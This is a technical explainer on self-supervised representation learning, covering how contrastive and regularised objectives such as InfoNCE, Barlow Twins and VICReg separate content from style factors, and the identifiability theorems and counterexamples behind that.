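# Content and style in self-supervised representations: which factors can be recovered, and how invariance helps generalisation

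## What are content, style and identifiability?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In the branch discussed here, the data come in pairs of *views*, which are related observations of the same underlying thing, such as two copies of one photograph with different crops and colours, or the picture and sound of the same second of video. The network, or *encoder*, turns each view into a vector of numbers, its *embedding*, and training adjusts the network until the two embeddings of a pair lie close together. An engineer can then freeze the encoder and fit a small predictor on top of it for a task where labels are scarce.

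This procedure doesn't specify which properties of the photograph the embedding should hold. One line of theory works out which ones it must hold by assuming that a few hidden variables, the *latent factors*, generated each observation. *Content* consists of the factors that both views share in every pair, and *style* consists of those that may differ between them. *Identifiability* means that ideal training on unlimited data recovers the factors, up to some stated ambiguity. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines content and style this way.

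### Alignment and collapse

For still images the views usually come from *augmentations*, random transformations such as crops, flips, blurs and colour changes. People pick these by hand so that the meaning of the image survives, which von Kügelgen and colleagues count as a weak form of supervision already. Write $g$ for the encoder and $(x,\tilde x)$ for a pair of views. The part of the training objective that pulls the pair together is *alignment*, for example

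$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 .$$

This objective is useless on its own, because an encoder can bring it to exactly zero by mapping every image to the same vector, which holds no information about the image. Researchers call this failure *collapse*. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary only within a lower-dimensional subspace. For example, a 128-number embedding might vary in only 40 directions.

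One remedy is contrastive learning, which adds *negative* examples. Training pulls the two views of one image together and pushes views of different images apart, and a constant encoder cannot do both.

The other remedy drops the negatives and regularises the embedding. Barlow Twins computes the correlation between each coordinate of one view's embedding and each coordinate of the other's, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. This makes the two views agree on each coordinate and keeps different coordinates from duplicating each other. VICReg penalises any coordinate whose variance shrinks, and any covariance between coordinates. BYOL and SimSiam have no such penalty and rely on an asymmetry between two copies of the network, created for example by blocking the gradient through one of them. This works in practice, but *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding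 Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out that slowly updated copies give no explicit control over how the embeddings are distributed.

Researchers also dispute how much control the explicit penalties give. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a regulariser that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal spread in all directions, and proved that this distribution minimises prediction risk over broad families of later tasks. A reply, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), found that the trained embeddings do not have this distribution and that the penalty stays small even when they are far from it. It also argued that natural tasks have structure that an uneven distribution can exploit. A regulariser may therefore keep an embedding from collapsing without producing the intended distribution, in which case theorems that assume the exact optimum may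 not apply.

Preventing collapse is also easier than reversing it. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) analyses a method that spreads embeddings out by following the gradient of their log-density. That gradient has no component along a direction in which the embeddings no longer vary. Adding noise before computing the gradient restores a component, but does not guarantee recovery from an exact collapse.

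### The InfoNCE loss, term by term

InfoNCE, the contrastive loss behind most of the theory, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It turns training into a multiple-choice problem: given one view, pick out its true partner from a line-up that also contains $M$ unrelated examples $x^-_1,\dots,x^-_M$. With embeddings scaled to unit length, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{g(x)^\top g(x^-_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

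The dot product $g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)$ measures how similar two embeddings are, from $-1$ to $1$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct candidate, so the whole expression is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier with $M+1$ classes. A collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same score, which is equivalent to guessing at random. Its loss is $\log(M+1)$, about 5.55 with 255 negatives, and any encoder that does better than guessing has a lower loss.

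Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)/\tau}+\sum_{i}e^{g(x)^\top g(x^-_i)/\tau}\Big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is alignment. For unit vectors, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2u^\top v$, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance. The right-hand term is large when $g(x)$ is close to many other embeddings, and lowering it pushes the embeddings apart.

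Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, made this exact in the limit of many negatives. As $M$ grows, $\mathcal{L}-\log M$ converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^\top g(\tilde x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{g(x)^\top g(x^-)/\tau}\Big],$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. Encoders that map both views of every pair to the same point minimise the alignment term. Encoders that spread the data evenly over the unit sphere, where such encoders exist, minimise the other one. The inner expectation there is, up to a constant, a smoothed estimate of how densely the embeddings fill the neighbourhood of $g(x)$. The average log-density of a distribution is minus its entropy. To minimise this term is therefore to maximise an estimate of the embedding's entropy, which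 is why later theorems can replace InfoNCE with the simpler objective "alignment minus entropy".

No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite set of images, because perfect alignment sends all augmented copies of an image to one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on the image dataset STL-10 with different weightings of the two terms, and the best encoders scored well on both. When the weight on alignment was too large relative to the weight on uniformity, the encoder mapped every input to the same vector, but below a ratio of about four, accuracy hardly depended on the weights. Training on the two terms directly gave 81.15% accuracy, against 80.46% with InfoNCE. On movie reviews, however, InfoNCE did better, with 77.51% against 73.76%. Reading InfoNCE as the sum of these two terms is exact in the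 limit of infinitely many negatives and a good guide for images, but the two objectives are not interchangeable when the number of negatives is finite.

### A renderer with content and style as inputs

To ask what an embedding recovers, one needs a story about what was there to recover. The standard story is a renderer, a function $f$ that takes the latent factors and produces the observation:

$$x=f(c,s),\qquad \tilde x=f(c,\tilde s).$$

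Here $c$ is content, $s$ is the style of one view and $\tilde s$ is the style of its partner. For example, a program might draw a single object on a plain background, using two numbers to set the object's shape (how elongated it is and how rounded its corners are) and a third to set its hue. To make a pair, the program draws an object, then redraws it with the same shape and a new hue, so shape is content and hue is style.

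von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that $f$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so that different factors always give different images. This is a real restriction. If the program sometimes renders the object in total darkness, hue leaves no trace in the image and no encoder can recover it. They do not assume that the factors are independent. Elongated objects may tend to be blue, and shape may even cause hue. In that case the second view is a counterfactual, the same object as it would have looked in another colour.

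Each style factor only needs some chance of changing in any given pair, alone or together with others. Hue is still style if the program redraws it in one pair out of ten.

**Content is whatever the pairs share, even if a person wouldn't call it meaningful.** If the program instead keeps the hue and redraws the shape, hue becomes content and shape becomes style, although the images and the renderer are the same as before. Similarly, among real augmentations, random crops on their own leave an image's background colour intact, which makes it content. The everyday senses of the two words, substance and decoration, often cause confusion in this literature.

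This account is also idealised. Real augmentation code changes pixels, and the theory has to translate each operation into a change in latent factors. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list this translation among the gaps between theory and practice, because the simple distributions that some proofs assume for the latent changes do not capture heavy crops.

### Why unpaired data cannot settle the matter

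Identifiability is an older idea than neural networks. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the textbook definition: a model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data,

$$P_{\theta_1}=P_{\theta_2}\;\Rightarrow\;\theta_1=\theta_2 .$$

Their example of a failure of identifiability is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases. This is a property of the model, so a better estimation method would not help.

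The same thing happens to latent factors. Hold the roundness of the object fixed, and let elongation $z_1$ and hue $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new factors are also independent standard Gaussians. A second renderer could take $(u_1,u_2)$, rotate them back and draw the picture as before, producing the same images with the same frequencies. But each of its factors is an equal mix of elongation and hue. Someone who sees only single images, even infinitely many, cannot tell which renderer produced them.

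It is tempting to blame the Gaussian, and if the renderer were linear that would be right. Linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian factors are identifiable up to order, sign and scale, and the method that recovers them, independent component analysis (ICA), is a standard tool. With a nonlinear renderer the escape closes. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave a version that needs only the rotation above and some bookkeeping:

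1. Start from any independent factors with a density. Pass each through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Pass each uniform variable through the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which makes it standard Gaussian.
3. Apply an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as the rotation by 45 degrees.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

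The transformed factors have exactly the same distribution as the original factors, but each one depends on all the original factors. Infinitely many matrices have this effect, so infinitely many different sets of factors could explain the same data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels, which is roughly what the theorem implies.

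The result holds for arbitrary renderers, but factors can become recoverable if the renderer is restricted or more is known about the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) recovers factors from unpaired data by assuming that the renderer roughly preserves distances. Time series also help, as do data from several domains whose styles vary enough. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) studies the multi-domain case.

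Paired views are another kind of extra information. In the running example, suppose the two views differ in hue by $\delta$ but have the same elongation. In the true account, one factor changes and the other stays the same. In the rival account, $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change, by $\delta/\sqrt2$ each. The views then share no factor, so knowing that they must share one rules out the rival account. von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, every account that mixes style into content fails in this way.

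The pairs still do not rule out every alternative set of factors. Suppose that roundness varies again, and that elongation and roundness are both content and are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the two by 45 degrees gives blends that are also the same in both views, so every pair is consistent with the blends.

### Grades of identifiability

Some ambiguity therefore remains even when training goes perfectly. Reizinger and colleagues compare it to colour coordinates. Red-green-blue and hue-saturation-value coordinates describe the same colours, and it is impossible to tell from an image which the renderer used. Theorems specify how much ambiguity remains by giving the class of maps that may relate the embedding to the true factors. We write $\hat c$ for the embedding of an observation with content $c$.

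*Block-identifiability* means that $\hat c=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, with no other restriction on $h$. The embedding therefore holds all of the content and nothing else. A user can train a flexible predictor for any task that depends on shape, and its output will stay the same when only the hue changes. However, individual coordinates need not have any particular meaning, and distances between embeddings need not reflect differences in shape. A linear classifier may also fail, since $h$ can distort the space in any way that keeps distinct points distinct.

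*Linear identifiability* means that $\hat c=Ac+b$ for an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$. Linear regression is then enough to recover any factor, and it needs few labels. Without noise, three labelled objects in general position determine the map for two shape numbers. The map also preserves midpoints, so averaging the embeddings of a short object and a long one with equally rounded corners gives the embedding of the object halfway between them. If $A$ is a rotation, the map preserves distances too. Proofs of linear identifiability require stronger assumptions about how the factors vary between views than proofs of weaker forms.

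*Component-wise identifiability* means that each coordinate of the embedding depends on only one factor, $\hat c_i=h_i(c_{\pi(i)})$, where $\pi$ is some reordering and each $h_i$ is an invertible function of one variable. A user can find the coordinate that tracks roundness, label it, set a threshold on it, or check whether a later predictor relies on it. The order and sign of the coordinates remain arbitrary, but this doesn't matter. As Nelson and colleagues remark, neither left to right nor right to left is the correct direction for horizontal position.

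Component-wise recovery usually requires extra assumptions, such as several data distributions or sparse influences between variables. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, tries to achieve it using the augmentations instead. In this setup, content factors fluctuate between views around a fixed mean, by amounts that depend on recorded augmentation strengths. If the factors respond differently to those strengths, then in a conditional Gaussian model these differences identify each factor up to order, scale and shift.

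Component-wise recovery implies linear recovery only when the one-variable functions $h_i$ are straight lines. The grades therefore don't strictly form a ladder, although people often present them as one, and that is fair for most purposes. ICA can turn a linear result into a component-wise one if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

All three grades compare the embedding with the factors that generated the data. Matching those factors is *structural* identifiability. Nelson and colleagues call a method *statistically* identifiable if two training runs produce the same embedding up to a rotation. This stability is weaker but easy to mistake for structural identifiability. Both embeddings could still mix elongation and hue in the same way. Structural identifiability requires assumptions about the renderer or the data that stability does not.

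### Probes and the R² score

Theorems about perfect training need checking on encoders whose training was not perfect. The usual instrument is a *probe*: freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for objects whose factors are on record, and train a simple predictor to recover a factor from the embedding. For a factor with true values $y_i$, predictions $\hat y_i$ and mean $\bar y$, the score on fresh data is

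$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean. A worse probe scores below 0. For a factor with categories, such as the class of an object, researchers report classification accuracy instead.

The probe has to match the grade of identifiability being tested. Suppose content is a single standard Gaussian number $c$ and the embedding is $c^3$. Content is then block-identified, and a flexible probe such as kernel ridge regression, which von Kügelgen and colleagues use, can approach an $R^2$ of 1. A linear probe reaches only 0.6 (the squared correlation between $c$ and $c^3$ is $3^2/15$) because it cannot undo the cube, even though the embedding retains all the information about $c$. Neither probe tests component-wise recovery, which requires comparing single coordinates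 with single factors.

High scores for style also need care, because they are ambiguous until one knows how the factors depend on each other. If elongation and hue have a correlation of 0.9, a linear probe can predict hue with an $R^2$ of 0.81 from an embedding that encodes elongation but not hue, by inferring hue from elongation. A score near zero is good evidence that the encoder has discarded style.

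The most common probe is a linear classifier for the object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Reizinger and colleagues object that this probe can only test for factors that matter to the categories. They add that capturing orientation as well does not raise an encoder's score, and that encoders that capture more factors sometimes score slightly lower. Photographs also come without a record of the factors that produced them, so most direct tests of identifiability use synthetic data or rendered scenes, where the experimenter set every factor.

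## Why does agreement between two views separate content from style?

Suppose that content is one number $c$, that style is one number $s$, and that an encoder outputs $c+0.5s$, which is mostly content with some style leaking in. The two views of a pair have the same $c$ but different styles. If the two styles are independent standard normal variables, the expected squared disagreement between the embeddings is

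$$\mathbb{E}\big[(0.5s-0.5\tilde s)^2\big]=0.25\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\tilde s)^2\big]=0.25\times 2=0.5 .$$

Content cancels when the two views are compared, so the penalty of 0.5 comes from the style that leaks into the representation. An encoder that outputs $c$ alone has no such penalty. If the style changed in only one pair out of ten, the penalty would fall to 0.05 but not to zero. It would be zero only if the style never changed between views, and a factor that never changes between views is content by definition.

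A deep network could still leak style in less obvious ways, such as only for very elongated objects or through a formula in which the changes nearly cancel. A constant encoder also has zero disagreement, so something has to make the network keep the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that ideal training solves both problems under a short list of conditions. In the dissertation *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, co-author Sharma (2024) summarises the result as an embedding that contains "all and only information about content".

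### What the theorems assume

The proofs use the renderer $f$ from before, now with $n_c$ content variables and $n_s$ style variables. To make a pair, draw $(c,s)$ and render $x=f(c,s)$. Then pick a random subset $A$ of the style variables, draw new values for them from a distribution that may depend on the old values, and leave everything else alone. Rendering again gives $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. The conditions are:

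1. Content is exactly the same in both views.
2. The renderer is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
3. The latent factors have a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere in their range.
4. Every style variable belongs to at least one subset $A$ that has a positive chance of being picked. When that subset comes up, the new values have a smooth density that is positive throughout some neighbourhood of the old values.

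Condition 3 ensures that the data cover the whole range of the factors, because a leak confined to a region without data would not increase the loss. It also excludes the case where content completely determines style. If hue were a strict function of shape, for example, the factors would lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no joint density.

Otherwise, the factors may depend on each other in any way. Earlier identifiability results typically required independent factors, and von Kügelgen and colleagues describe theirs as the first to allow arbitrary dependence.

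Condition 4 allows a style to change rarely or together with other styles. However, the styles in $A$ must be able to move by small amounts in every direction, including directions in which only one of them moves.

Another assumption is that $n_c$ is known, because it sets the number of coordinates that must agree.

### Three ways to avoid collapse

von Kügelgen and colleagues proved one theorem for each of three training methods. The methods differ in how they stop the encoder from discarding everything.

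In the generative version, an engineer fits a complete model of the pairs, with its own renderer $\hat f$, its own split into content and style, and its own rule for changing the styles. If the model has the same form as the true process, satisfies the same conditions and matches the distribution of the pairs exactly, then its inverse $\hat f^{-1}$ block-identifies content. Such a model can't collapse, because it has to reproduce the images. The result is relevant to some existing variational autoencoders that learn from grouped images, but generative models of this kind scale poorly to complex images.

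In the second version the engineer trains an encoder $g$ directly and restricts it to be smooth and invertible. It outputs $n_c+n_s$ numbers, and training aligns only the first $n_c$ of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)_{1:n_c}-g(\tilde x)_{1:n_c}\rVert^2 .$$

An invertible encoder preserves all the information in the image, so it cannot be constant. But requiring invertibility limits the choice of architectures to a few, such as normalising flows, which are networks in which every layer can be undone. The common self-supervised methods don't use such architectures.

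The third version drops invertibility and rewards entropy instead. The encoder outputs $n_c$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the differential entropy of the embedding. This is the "alignment minus entropy" objective that InfoNCE approximates when there are many negatives, so this theorem comes closest to ordinary practice.

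Keeping the outputs between 0 and 1 matters because, without limits, the encoder could keep doubling them and gain entropy each time. Letting style into the outputs would also increase their spread. Within the cube set by these bounds, entropy has a maximum, and the proof shows that content can reach it without style.

### The uniform map

The map $h=g\circ f$ takes the true factors to the aligned part of the embedding. All three proofs first show that a perfectly trained encoder gives both views in almost every pair the same value, $h(c,s)=h(c,\tilde s)$.

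For the invertible encoder, the true inverse $f^{-1}$ is a permitted choice, and its first $n_c$ outputs are the true content, which is identical in both views. The smallest possible loss is therefore zero, and the first $n_c$ outputs of any encoder that reaches it must agree across the two views for almost every pair. For the generative model, the inferred content agrees across the views of every pair the model generates. These pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, so the inferred content must agree on real pairs too.

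The entropy objective is harder because it has two terms, and in general the best compromise might sacrifice a little alignment for more entropy. The proof rules this out by exhibiting an encoder that is perfect on both. It uses the *Darmois construction*, which turns any continuous variables into independent uniform ones:

$$d_1(c)=P(C_1\le c_1),\qquad d_2(c)=P(C_2\le c_2\mid C_1=c_1),\qquad\dots$$

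If the content is an object's elongation and roundness, the first coordinate of $d$ is the object's percentile for elongation among all objects, and the second is its percentile for roundness among objects with the same elongation. Percentiles are uniformly distributed by construction. The second percentile is independent of the first because it is computed only among objects with the same elongation, even if elongation and roundness are strongly correlated.

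Take the encoder that inverts the renderer, throws away style and applies $d$. Its embeddings of the two views always agree, because they depend only on content. Its outputs are uniformly distributed on the cube, so they have the highest entropy possible there, namely zero. This encoder optimises both terms of the loss, so any other encoder with the same total loss must also align perfectly and have uniformly distributed outputs.

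Hyvarinen and Pajunen had used the same construction to show that independence alone cannot identify the factors behind single observations. Here it shows only that the minimum exists, so a trained network need not compute percentiles.

### The contradiction that excludes style

The next step is to show that if $h$ agrees on almost every pair, it does not depend on style. The proofs of all three theorems use the same argument by contradiction.

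Suppose $h$ depends on some style variable $s_l$. Then the derivative of one coordinate of $h$ with respect to $s_l$ is nonzero at some point $(c^*,s^*)$. Because $h$ is smooth, the derivative keeps its sign nearby, so that coordinate strictly rises or strictly falls as $s_l$ varies in a small interval around $s_l^*$. Any small change in $s_l$ alone therefore changes the embedding.

By condition 4, some subset $A$ that contains $s_l$ has a positive chance of being picked, and the new styles have positive density near the old ones. If the first view has factors $(c^*,s^*)$ and the second differs only by a small shift in $s_l$, their embeddings differ. This exact pair has probability zero, but $h$ is continuous, so the embeddings still differ after small enough changes to the content, the old styles and the new styles. Conditions 3 and 4 give this region of pairs positive probability. But a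 perfectly trained encoder gives both views the same embedding in almost every pair, so $h$ cannot depend on $s_l$.

The argument holds however weakly the embedding depends on style. Even if style affects the embedding only for very elongated objects, or only by a millionth of a unit, the embeddings of the two views still differ with positive probability.

### Does all of the content survive?

Block-identifiability requires the embedding to exclude style and keep every content variable. For an invertible encoder, the second requirement follows from counting variables and outputs. Suppose the content variables are elongation and roundness, the style variable is hue, and the two aligned outputs held only elongation. The one remaining output would have to store both roundness and hue, which no smooth invertible map can do.

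If the encoder isn't required to be invertible, the entropy term has to prevent the embedding from leaving out content. If a two-number embedding depended only on elongation, its values would lie on a curve in the square, so they could not fill the square evenly. To show that a map that fills the cube evenly is invertible, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a result from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) about smooth maps between spaces of equal dimension.

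That last step is slightly too strong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* that a smooth map with uniform output need not be invertible overall. For example, let content be a radius between 0 and 1 and an angle between 0 and 540 degrees, and let the encoder plot each object at that radius and angle in a disc. Objects with the same radius at 10 and 370 degrees land on the same point. Half of the disc is covered twice, but the points can still fill the disc evenly if the objects that land in that half are correspondingly rarer. A smooth change of shape then turns the disc into a square and keeps the points evenly spread. The resulting embedding is perfectly aligned and has maximum entropy, but it gives the same representation to objects that differ only by a full turn in angle.

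In this example the map is invertible in a small neighbourhood of any one object, and Cai and colleagues claim this local form of recovery for their own theorem. Content can be recovered globally if the map is also *proper*. Roughly, this means that as contents approach the edge of their range, their embeddings must approach the edge of the cube. The proof that style is excluded does not use this step, so it still holds, as do the theorems for generative models and invertible encoders.

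Other regularisers can lose much more content. Barlow Twins asks only that the coordinates be uncorrelated, and von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that the percentile encoder also reaches the optimum of that objective, but that an encoder at that optimum need not maximise entropy. It is easy to construct a case where this matters. Let elongation $c_1$ and roundness $c_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the embedding be

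$$\Big(c_1,\ \tfrac{c_1^2-1}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

Both coordinates of this embedding have variance 1, are uncorrelated, and agree perfectly across views. The embedding therefore already minimises the Barlow Twins loss, although it contains no information about roundness. Maximising entropy would rule it out, because its values lie on a parabola.

### Styles that move together

Condition 4 fails more easily than the others in practice. Let $s_1$ be the brightness of an object and $s_2$ the brightness of its background, and suppose that the augmentation brightens or darkens the whole picture. Both variables then shift by the same random amount $\delta$:

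$$\tilde s_1-\tilde s_2=(s_1+\delta)-(s_2+\delta)=s_1-s_2 .$$

Both brightnesses change in every pair, but their difference never does, so an encoder can output the difference and still agree across the two views. The contradiction argument fails because it requires pairs in which $s_1$ changes while $s_2$ stays nearly constant, and this augmentation never produces such pairs.

The theorem's conditions hold again if we treat the difference as content and the sum as style, but there is then one more content variable than the engineer counted on. If the engineer chose a two-number embedding to hold elongation and roundness, it now has only two coordinates for three unchanging quantities. Any pair of functions of these three quantities that fills the square evenly has the same minimal loss, so the embedding may encode contrast at the expense of some information about shape.

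Changes that come in fixed steps have a similar effect. If an augmentation rotates pictures only by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, an object's orientation changes every time, but its tilt from the nearest quarter turn does not. An encoder can keep that tilt without reducing the agreement between views. For styles to disappear completely, augmentations should vary them continuously and separately, and image operations rarely do both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues list correlated style changes as one likely way that real augmentations violate their conditions.

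### The simulation

To test the entropy theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content variables and five style variables, all normally distributed. A small neural network with three layers, chosen so that it is almost surely invertible, served as the renderer. (Its activation function has a kink, so it isn't strictly smooth.) For each pair, an independent flip of a biased coin decided whether each style variable changed, and the new values scattered around the old ones. The encoder had five outputs. They trained it with InfoNCE for 300,000 steps, and at each step it had to pick out every view's partner from 6,144 candidates. Kernel ridge regression then predicted the true factors from the embedding. The scores are averages over three runs:

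| Chance that each style changes | Correlations within content and within style | Style depends on content | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Content is almost perfectly predictable in every setting, as expected from the theorem. When the factors are independent, style is almost unpredictable, even when each style variable stays the same in a quarter of the pairs.

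The 0.80 in the last row may not be a failure to separate content from style, because style in that setting is a linear function of content plus noise. A probe can therefore predict much of style from content, just as it could predict hue from elongation when the two were correlated. If content accounts for four fifths of the variance of a style variable, an embedding that held only content would score 0.8 on it.

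The theorem shows that the embedding is a function of content, but this doesn't make it independent of style. When style depends on content, any embedding that captures all of the content is also statistically dependent on style.

This explanation does not cover the third row, where the content variables correlate with each other, and so do the style variables, but style is independent of content. An encoder that had discarded style would score about zero there. The score is 0.37, so some style information must have reached the embedding, possibly because five strongly correlated content variables vary almost as if there were fewer of them, which leaves the encoder with spare capacity. Some of the 0.80 may then be leakage too. Predicting style from the true content and comparing that score with the embedding's would separate leakage from style that is predictable from content.

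Linear regression also recovered content in the hardest setting, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although block-identifiability does not guarantee that a linear probe will work.

### Too few or too many dimensions

In the simulation, the embedding had as many coordinates as there were content variables. When von Kügelgen and colleagues instead used fewer coordinates, the encoder learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content, and when they used more, it also encoded style in the extra ones.

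The first result follows from the proof. Let the embedding be a single number and let the content be elongation and roundness. The percentile of elongation is perfectly aligned and uniform, as is the percentile of roundness or of any smooth blend of the two. These all score equally well on the objective, and whichever one the network learns will lack information that a later task may need. The embedding still excludes style in every case, because content alone can reach the optimum.

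This is no longer true when the embedding has more coordinates than there are content variables. If an embedding with three coordinates depended on only two content variables, its values would lie on a surface inside the cube. The differential entropy of a distribution on a surface is minus infinity, so the loss would be infinite. Any encoder with a finite loss must therefore also depend on style.

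A small calculation shows how much style it brings in. Suppose that the content coordinates are already uniform and that one spare coordinate holds $ks$, a scaled copy of a style variable that is independent of content. (For simplicity, let this coordinate take any value.) If the two views have independent standard normal styles, the disagreement costs $2k^2$ and the entropy grows by $\log k$, apart from a constant. The loss

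$$2k^2-\log k$$

is smallest at $k=0.5$. The optimal encoder therefore leaks style at half its natural scale and accepts an expected disagreement of 0.5, the same as in the example that opened this section. The difference is that this leak has a coordinate of its own. A probe can simply multiply by two and recover the style perfectly. If the style moves less between views, so that its mean squared change is $v$ instead of 2, the best scale is $1/\sqrt{2v}$, and the style takes up more of the embedding.

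InfoNCE uses a smoothed estimate of density, which, unlike exact entropy, stays finite even when the embeddings lie on a surface. Filling spare coordinates with style therefore lowers the training loss by only a finite amount, and the network may or may not learn to do it. In experiments with rendered images, where the number of content variables is unknown and depends on the augmentation, von Kügelgen and colleagues used eight coordinates throughout and found that the results were mostly robust to this choice.

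Later theorems have mostly kept the assumption that the size of the shared block is known. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) extends the result to any number of views, each of which may show only some of the factors, but still makes this assumption. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) does not require the block sizes, but it applies to unpaired data from several domains. None of these theorems gives a way to choose the width of the embedding when training on pairs of augmented photographs.

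### Augmentations as counterfactuals

A structural causal model makes precise the sense in which von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the second view as a counterfactual. It assigns each variable a formula in terms of its causes and some background noise:

$$c=f_c(u_c),\qquad s=f_s(c,u_s),\qquad x=f(c,s).$$

The noise terms $u_c$ and $u_s$ stand for everything about this particular object that the model leaves unexplained. To compute a counterfactual, we infer the noise from the original picture, change the formula for style, for example by adding a random shift to the hue, and then run the model again with the same noise. Content stays the same because neither its formula nor its noise has changed, and the new picture shows the same object in another colour.

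A counterfactual view differs from a second picture of a similar object. Suppose that long objects in a collection tend to be blue, and the first picture shows a long blue one. Another long object from the collection will probably be blue too, and its corners may have a different roundness. The counterfactual keeps the roundness exactly and may make the object red, even though the collection contains few long red objects. An engineer who shifts the colours of a photograph approximates this counterfactual without knowing the model, because the photograph already contains the details that the noise terms represent.

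The counterfactual reading requires content to come before style in the causal order. If a scene's background determined which animal stands in it, changing the background and rerunning the model could also change the animal, and the two views would no longer share it. Swapping the background in a photo while keeping the animal would then not produce a counterfactual of that model. However, the proofs don't depend on this reading, because they use only the distribution of the pairs. Edited photos can meet the proofs' conditions whether content causes style or style causes content.

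*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) also uses this proof structure for two views that come from different renderers, and trains a separate encoder for each kind of data.

### From the ideal optimum to a trained network

All three theorems assume that the encoder reaches the global minimum of the loss with unlimited data. In practice, training optimises a non-convex loss on a finite dataset and estimates entropy from a finite number of negatives. von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they don't bound how much style remains in the representation when the loss is near, but not at, its minimum.

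An encoder can be close to the minimum and still depend substantially on style. Suppose a style variable shifts between views by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. The leaky encoder $c+0.5s$ then has an expected disagreement of $0.25\times0.01=0.0025$, which is 200 times smaller than when the styles were independent. The theorem still excludes this leak at the exact minimum, but removing it reduces the disagreement so little that training may well stop first. In theory it matters only whether a style can change, but in practice the size and frequency of the changes matter too.

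Engineers get better results when they augment both views than when they pair an original with one augmented copy. This may be because two augmented views vary more, as von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest, since a style differs between them if either augmentation changed it. If each augmentation changes a given style three times out of four, an original and its copy differ in that style in 75% of pairs, while two augmented copies differ in about 94%.

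The loss in the theorem also differs slightly from the one used in practice. Cai and colleagues warn that InfoNCE and the objective with exact entropy need not have the same minimisers, even with unlimited negatives. They can differ on the cube because an embedding near a wall has neighbours on only one side. A loss that penalises close neighbours therefore favours crowding towards the walls, while entropy favours an even spread. On a sphere, which has no walls, an even spread is optimal for both. This mismatch should affect the exclusion of style less than the exact form of the embedding, because excluding style requires only that an encoder that ignores style can do as well on the spreading term as any other encoder.

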